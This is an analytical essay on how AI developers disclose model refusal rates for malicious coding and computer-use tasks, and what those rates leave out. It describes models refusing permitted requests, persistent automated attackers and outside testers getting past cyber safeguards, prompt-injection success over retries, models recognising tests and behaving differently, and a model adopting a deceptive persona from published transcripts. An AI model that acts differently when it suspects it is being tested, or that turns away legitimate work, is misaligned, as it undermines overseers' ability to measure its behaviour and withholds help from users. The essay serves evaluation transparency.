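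The Opus 5.5 card also reports that the model got worse on tracking and surveillance in a separate test of longer chat conversations. Opus 5.5 may have lost much of what Opus 5 gained on tasks that target private individuals, which would also explain why its rate is so close to Opus 4.8's 81.70 percent. This can't be confirmed without results for each area.

Opus 5 looks more like an exception than the start of a trend. Among the Opus models released since the middle of 2026, Opus 5 refused about 94 percent of computer tasks, while the models before and after it each refused about 80 percent.

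### Whether capability explains refusals

A more capable model might refuse more often because it is better at recognizing a harmful purpose. It might just as plausibly refuse less often, because it mistakes fewer legitimate requests for harmful ones or because its developer trains it to work longer without stopping.

Anthropic combines many capability tests into an index. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports index scores of 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic gives scores for two newer models in its October summary. The table below sets these against the latest refusal rates:

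| Model | Capability index | Malicious coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161 | 90.7% | 85.71% |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 83.6% | 93.75% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 167.93 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 169.12 | 81.0% | 79.5% |

The two most capable models refused the fewest computer tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused the fewest coding requests. But four models are far too few to establish a trend. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are nearly equal on the index, yet each leads the other by about 7 or 8 points on one of the tests, which is as large as most of the differences between the older and newer models. Anthropic may also have recalculated the index between July and October.

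Mythos 5.1 is a clearer counterexample because it refused more often than Opus 5.5, a model of similar ability. In the October summary, its refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher on the coding requests and 8 points higher on the computer tasks. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, and Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. Less capable models don't necessarily refuse more either, since Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than all of these models and refused least.

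Model size doesn't explain the refusal rates any better. Anthropic doesn't give exact sizes in these comparisons, but it places Haiku 4.5 in its small, fast class, and Opus is a larger class than Sonnet. In November 2025, computer-use refusal rates rose with size among the 4.5 models, but Opus 4.1, an older large model, refused fewer tasks than Haiku 4.5. In October 2026, the rates among the 5.5 models were flat or fell slightly as size increased.

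### Changes in training and policy

Changes in training explain the pattern better, though mostly because they could explain almost any pattern. Anthropic credited better safety training for Sonnet 4.5's gain on prohibited coding requests. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi suggests that the model's apparent decline came from Anthropic removing some training to avoid making it dishonest. He reports setbacks in computer use, prompt injection and adversarial situations, and calls this cause only "likely". If he is right, a refusal rate can fall as a side effect of fixing a different problem.

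Anthropic has also explained why progress in chat may not carry over to computer use. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's view that standard alignment training is "likely less effective in GUI settings", where a model works through a graphical interface. Anthropic based this on pilot tests in which some kinds of misuse were absent or much rarer when the model worked only with text. This would help explain why coding and computer-use rates often move independently, as they did for Sonnet 5.

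Changes in style can affect the refusal rate too. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 raises concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models and may ask what a requested item is for before starting work. A grader must decide whether such a question counts as a refusal. This habit could therefore change Sonnet 5's refusal rate even if the model ended up helping the same users.

A looser policy on hacking probably doesn't explain Opus 5.5's results. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as Opus 5's, and it ran the misuse tests on both models without the additional safeguards. Those safeguards might still influence training indirectly. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic may see less need for Opus 5.5 to handle them cautiously. This is speculative, and it wouldn't explain the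 fall on computer tasks, most of which don't involve hacking.

The results for permitted requests support a more modest explanation, which is that much of the variation comes from where each model draws the line. In the Mythos Preview comparison, the order of the three models on refusing malicious requests is exactly the reverse of their order on helping with permitted ones:

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests helped |
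|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 96.72% | 92.75% |
| Opus 4.6 | 83.31% | 93.84% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 80.94% | 97.47% |

The July results for Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 show almost the same pattern. Opus 5.5 continues it, with the lowest refusal rate and the highest rate of help among the models in its card. When a developer changes how readily a model refuses, one rate rises and the other falls, even if the model is no better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones.

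A model can improve even if its refusal rate barely changes. Opus 4.6 refused 83.3 percent of malicious coding requests, and Opus 5 refused 83.6 percent when Anthropic re-scored it in September, almost no change in half a year. But Opus 5 helped with 99.7 percent of permitted requests, compared with 93.8 percent for Opus 4.6, so it turned away far less legitimate work. The two models were scored on different versions of the test. If Opus 5's version differed only in having harder malicious requests, its result would be more impressive.

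Opus 5.5's greater helpfulness doesn't make up for its lower refusal rate. Subtracting the percentage of permitted requests a model didn't help with from its refusal rate, as for Sonnet 4.5's covert requests, gives scores of 83.3 for Opus 5 in September and 83.2 for Haiku 5.5 in October. Opus 5.5 would score at most 81.0 even if it helped with every permitted request. These differences are within the margin of error, so Opus 5.5 may distinguish permitted requests from prohibited ones as well as the other two models do.

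## What the cards leave out

Developers often publish refusal rates without the information readers need to interpret them. Anthropic publishes more than any other developer, but its recent results don't show how many refusals a user could get past by retrying, how the grader treats partial help, or how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. xAI no longer publishes an agentic rate for fraud or harassment, and Google DeepMind published no rate for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The law requires developers to publish almost none of this information. They have good reasons to keep some test material private, but those reasons don't apply to most of what is missing.

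### Results given in words

In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that safeguards brought the coding safety scores "close to 100%". If that phrase covers anything from 95 to 99.5 percent, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent. Anthropic gave exact figures for other tests with safeguards on in the same card, including 89 percent for Opus 4 on prompt injection and 98.76 percent, with a margin of error, on harmful chat requests.

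Anthropic also wrote in the May card that long conversations "sometimes" led to responses that weren't clearly harmless. In September it ran new tests, with conversations of up to 15 turns on subjects such as romance scams and surveillance. Sonnet 4 failed 20 to 40 percent of the tests in several risk areas, although in May it had responded harmlessly to 99 percent of single requests. The September tests were more targeted and perhaps harder, but readers could not have inferred such a high failure rate from the word "sometimes."

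### Missing and late tests

The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no result for malicious computer use. Its chapter on agentic safety covers malicious code and prompt injection. The May card had at least described tests of computer-use misuse. Anthropic published Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate for such misuse in November, about two months after customers got the model. For the September card, Anthropic tested the model on a virtual computer only against prompt injection, which endangers honest users. Without safeguards, the model resisted 78.0 percent of those attacks.

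Sometimes the whole card is late. Nolan noted on July 17, 2025 that xAI had released Grok 4 without one. The card is dated August 20, but that is when it was last updated, so there may have been an earlier version. If not, customers used Grok 4 as an agent for more than a month before they could see its AgentHarm rate. In the card, xAI gave a good reason for running that test, and it already applied in July: an agent can execute real function calls and so carries risks that a chatbot doesn't.

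In the August 2026 card for Grok 4.6, xAI published 19 tests of the model's ability in coding, office work, engineering and AI research. Only HackerBench clearly measures whether Grok 4.6 refuses harmful agentic work. xAI also gave an unrestricted version of the model to outside evaluators and reports that they corroborated its findings on cyber capabilities, but the card doesn't name the evaluators or give their results.

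xAI revised the card five days after publication and corrected the results of HackerBench and three other tests. The list of changes omits the old values, so a reader who has only the revised card can't tell whether the HackerBench error was trivial.

### Rates with and without safeguards

A model's refusal rate without safeguards can be a poor guide to how often the product refuses. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) still summarizes results that Anthropic published in October 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 in Claude Code. Without safeguards, the two models refused nearly the same share of malicious requests, 69.4 percent for Haiku 4.5 and 70.0 percent for Haiku 3.5. With safeguards, Haiku 4.5 refused 99.2 percent and Haiku 3.5 refused 79.9 percent.

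For the autumn 2026 models, the hub gives only rates measured without the extra product safeguards. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more malicious coding requests than Claude Opus 5.5, but given the earlier result, that order may not hold in Claude Code with all the safeguards on.

xAI leaves out the opposite half. It ran HackerBench with its standard safeguards and published no refusal rate for the model without them. According to xAI, "some deployment surfaces" also have filters on what users enter, but the card doesn't list which ones. Someone who reaches Grok 4.6 through one of the third-party gateways that offer it can't tell whether the 6.9 percent compliance rate applies there.

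### Categories, severity and partial help

Anthropic stopped separating overt and covert coding requests soon after its worst result under that split. Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards had refused about 96 percent of overt requests and 52 percent of covert ones. In October 2025, after updating and expanding the test, Anthropic gave a single figure of 66.9 percent for the same model.

Anthropic probably didn't just pool the two old sets. A mix of one overt request for every two covert ones would almost exactly reproduce the figure without safeguards, but it would give about 97.5 percent with safeguards, and Anthropic reported 95.5 percent. Readers can't tell whether the model remained weak on covert requests.

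The cards also don't report how severe failures are. Anthropic acknowledged in the Sonnet 4.5 card that its pass-or-fail grading of long conversations doesn't distinguish minor failures from serious ones. The published rates for coding and computer use have the same limitation.

In one of the conversation tests, a user supplied part of a design file that contained signs of a firearm. In a few runs, Sonnet 4.5 gave high-level help with the file before recognizing the violation and refusing to continue. A grader could count this as a refusal because the model stopped, or as compliance because the user got some help. If one agentic run in ten ended this way, that choice would change the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

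The grader's identity also matters. For ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, Anthropic discloses that the model under test also judged whether its own exploits used the intended weakness. Anthropic doesn't name the grader for Opus 5's refusal tests, so readers can't check for a similar conflict of interest there.

### Users who keep trying

The refusal rates for malicious users are averages over single attempts, although these users can retry as easily as third-party attackers can. Anthropic does measure retries by third parties, and its prompt-injection results show how often an attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, the chance of success rose from 0.2 percent on one attempt to 2.0 percent within 15, and against Claude Opus 4.8 it rose from 0.5 to 5.5 percent.

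The missing figure, the share of prompts that a user with ten tries could have got past, could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent for Opus 5.5 in the October coding test. The model failed about 116 times across 61 prompts. The user could have got past 12 prompts if those failures were concentrated on as few as possible, or all 61 if they were spread out. Anthropic has already done the runs, so it could publish the true figure without another test.

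One published experiment does put an agent under sustained pressure. To improve its cyber classifiers, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training. The attacker tried to get other models to complete realistic hacking tasks. It could use up to 400 turns, split a task into small steps, and rewind or restart when a model blocked it.

Claude Opus 4.6, which had no blocking cyber safeguards, completed most of the tasks, as did Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with their default safeguards. Claude Fable 5, which launched with much stricter classifiers, completed 5 percent. Anthropic doesn't consider this a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

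These results are far worse than ordinary refusal rates would suggest. Opus 4.8 refused between 89 and 95 percent of malicious coding prompts, depending on the version of the test, yet a persistent attacker still completed most of its tasks. The two tests used different tasks, so the whole gap can't be attributed to persistence. The summary omits the number of tasks and the exact rates for the three Opus models.

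Outside testers spent longer on a narrower question, mostly using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs found a way to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt it to the launch version of the safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed. The testers' effort is a useful measure because it shows how hard a safeguard is to bypass, as well as whether it can fail.

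xAI has published less about pressure on agents. The AgentHarm rates in its Grok 4 card and in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) come from runs without jailbreaks. For Grok 4.6, xAI reports that long jailbreak attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. This figure combines several kinds of attack, and xAI doesn't state whether the model had tools.

### What the summaries contain

Many readers will see a summary instead of a 190-page card. The hub has 19 entries on Claude models or pairs of models, and only four include a rate from the coding or computer-use refusal tests.

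In the hub, the entry for Haiku 5.5 includes both malicious-use rates, which had risen considerably since Haiku 4.5. The entry for Opus 5.5 covers disordered eating, attempts to leave a sandbox, and catastrophic risks, but includes neither rate. Opus 5.5's two rates appear only as comparisons in Haiku 5.5's entry, where a customer interested in Opus 5.5 might not look.

The hub's entries omit some good results, so a rule of publishing only good results wouldn't explain the omissions. Opus 5's entry leaves out its computer-use rate, which tied for the highest in the series, and Sonnet 4.5's entry leaves out its near-perfect score on prohibited coding requests. Anthropic describes the entries as selections and refers readers to the full cards. Because of these gaps, readers can't use the hub to track how refusal rates changed from one model to the next.

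The entry for Claude Fable 5.1 has a more serious problem. Under the heading "Agentic Coding", it describes how the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, performed in two unnamed scenarios, and concludes that such models would need substantial human direction. The wording matches the June entry on Mythos 5, where the scenarios are the simulated influence campaigns, and was probably carried over by mistake. Fable 5.1's own underlying model, tested as Claude Mythos 5.1, scored much higher in those campaigns. Someone who read only the summary would see the older, more reassuring finding.

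### Evaluation awareness

A model sometimes recognizes that it is being tested. If it refuses more often when it recognizes a test, its measured refusal rate will be higher than its rate with real users.

Suppose a model notices the test in a share a of runs and refuses every time it notices. If the measured refusal rate is R, the rate in the remaining runs is

(R − a) / (1 − a)

A model might refuse in 81 percent of runs, including every run in which it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 9 percent of runs, its refusal rate in the rest is about 79 percent, a small correction. If it suspects a test in half of the runs, its refusal rate in the rest is 62 percent. The effect could therefore be negligible or very large, depending on how often the model suspects a test, which the cards don't report alongside the refusal rates.

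There are figures on evaluation awareness for other tests. Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 9 percent of the scenarios in its automated behavioral audit, even after filtering out prompts that might give the test away. The audit covered cooperation with misuse, but the 9 percent figure is for all scenarios combined. In a separate test of whether models take destructive actions under time pressure, Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9 percent of transcripts, compared with roughly 1 percent for Opus 4.6.

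When Opus 4.7 treated a scenario as a possible test, it was usually because the simulated tool results were inconsistent. This is a particular concern for agentic misuse tests because the fake accounts, closed networks or simulated tools they need to prevent real harm also make them easier to recognize.

Models that are better at judging users' intentions may also be better at recognizing tests. Anthropic suspects that Opus 4.5's evaluation awareness came partly from training it to reason about why a user is asking for something. That reasoning should also help a model recognize that a request for forum members' names is really a search for gambling addicts, so a developer can't simply train it away.

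Awareness could also lower the measured refusal rate. A model that concludes the bank account is fake might complete the transfer because nobody will lose money. The formula above covers only cases where awareness leads to refusal.

A developer could start by counting the transcripts in which the model mentions a test and reporting the refusal rate without them. This would miss transcripts in which the model noticed the test but didn't mention it. Anthropic looked for such cases in its audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. The hub contains no analysis of this kind for the 61 coding prompts or the 112 computer tasks.

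### Outside audits of disclosure

Researchers have measured how much developers disclose, though not specifically about misuse. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Leon Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agent products, using public documents and correspondence with developers. They found no published internal safety results for 25 products and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, four had a published evaluation of agentic safety.

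The companies discussed here are unusually open by this standard. But the index mainly records whether a developer has published something, so a result of "close to 100%" counts as a disclosure whether or not readers can interpret it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, scores companies on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, computing power, and use after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean each company became less open. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. These scores are weak evidence about misuse testing, since a company could score well by documenting its training data even if it published no refusal rate for its agents.

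### What the law requires

California's transparency law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most agentic misuse falls far below these thresholds. An extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 may have reached 17 organizations. If each had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the damage threshold.

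A developer can therefore comply with the law without testing whether its agent refuses fraud, stalking or spam. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (last updated December 30, 2025) states that it complies with the California law. Half a year later, xAI published the Grok 4.5 card without an AgentHarm rate, which the law didn't require. The law also lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as they describe and justify the redactions.

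The European Union asks for more testing but not much more publication. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, and to document the results for regulators. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies send a detailed report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so regulators may learn things about agentic misuse that customers don't.

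### Reasons for keeping tests private

Publishing a test could help criminals, which is a strong reason to withhold some of the material. The covert coding prompts come with files of working malicious code, so publishing them would amount to distributing malware. The case for withholding one-sentence requests, such as asking for ransomware, is much weaker, because criminals can think of those on their own and Anthropic itself prints examples of them.

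Publishing which prompts succeeded would help an attacker more than publishing the prompts alone. Rates by category reveal much less, though they do show where a model is weak. Anthropic accepted that risk when it published Sonnet 4.5's poor result on covert coding requests, and doing so also warned companies building on the model.

The other main reason is contamination. If test prompts appear on the web, later models may train on them and do well on those prompts without becoming safer in general. Developers care about this. xAI, for example, cites resistance to contamination as a reason for choosing one of its coding benchmarks.

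An early version of Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's own experiments. Anthropic thinks this happened because the model had trained on transcripts that the company had published. The example concerns behavior in a role, not refusal scores, but it shows that published research material can end up in a model's training data.

The risk of contamination justifies hiding a test's prompts while the test is in use, but not its grading rule, number of runs, or results by category, because a model can't learn the answers from a table of percentages. Once a developer retires a test, that risk no longer justifies hiding the prompts either. Anthropic no longer reports results on its set of 150 prohibited coding requests, so it could release the requests that are safe to publish without compromising a current test.

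Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking whether it is too easy. A developer could partly address this by letting an independent evaluator read the prompts and regrade a sample of the runs in confidence. A public benchmark such as AgentHarm lets anyone examine what a score means, but its tasks are more likely to end up in models' training data.

### The minimum for an interpretable rate

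A refusal rate needs about half a page of supporting information:

- The number of harmful tasks in each category, with a harmless-to-publish example and a note on whether users state their purpose or hide it.
- The number of runs per task, and the share of tasks on which the model helped at least once.
- The rule for partial help, who or what did the grading, and how often human reviewers agreed with it.
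- Which safeguards were on. If the product has others, the rate with those on as well.
- The rate of help on permitted tasks of a similar kind.
- The previous model's result on the same version of the test.

Severity scores and awareness rates would make the result more useful, but they require extra judgment or research. Each item in the list is either a design decision the developer has already made or a number it could get from its existing runs with some checking.

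The following table applies part of this list to four published tests:

| | Anthropic, coding, Oct. 2026 | Anthropic, computer use, Oct. 2026 | xAI, HackerBench, Aug. 2026 | OpenAI, Operator with o3, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of harmful tasks | 61 | 112 | Not given | Not given |
| Runs per task | 10 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Results by category | No | No | No | Yes |
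| Tasks with help at least once | No | No | No | No |
| Safeguards specified | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Not clearly |
| Permitted tasks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Previous model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's coding test comes closest to giving customers the detail they need. With a breakdown by category and a count of the prompts that ever succeeded, a customer could tell whether an 81 percent refusal rate means the model sometimes fails on all the requests or consistently fails on the same dozen.
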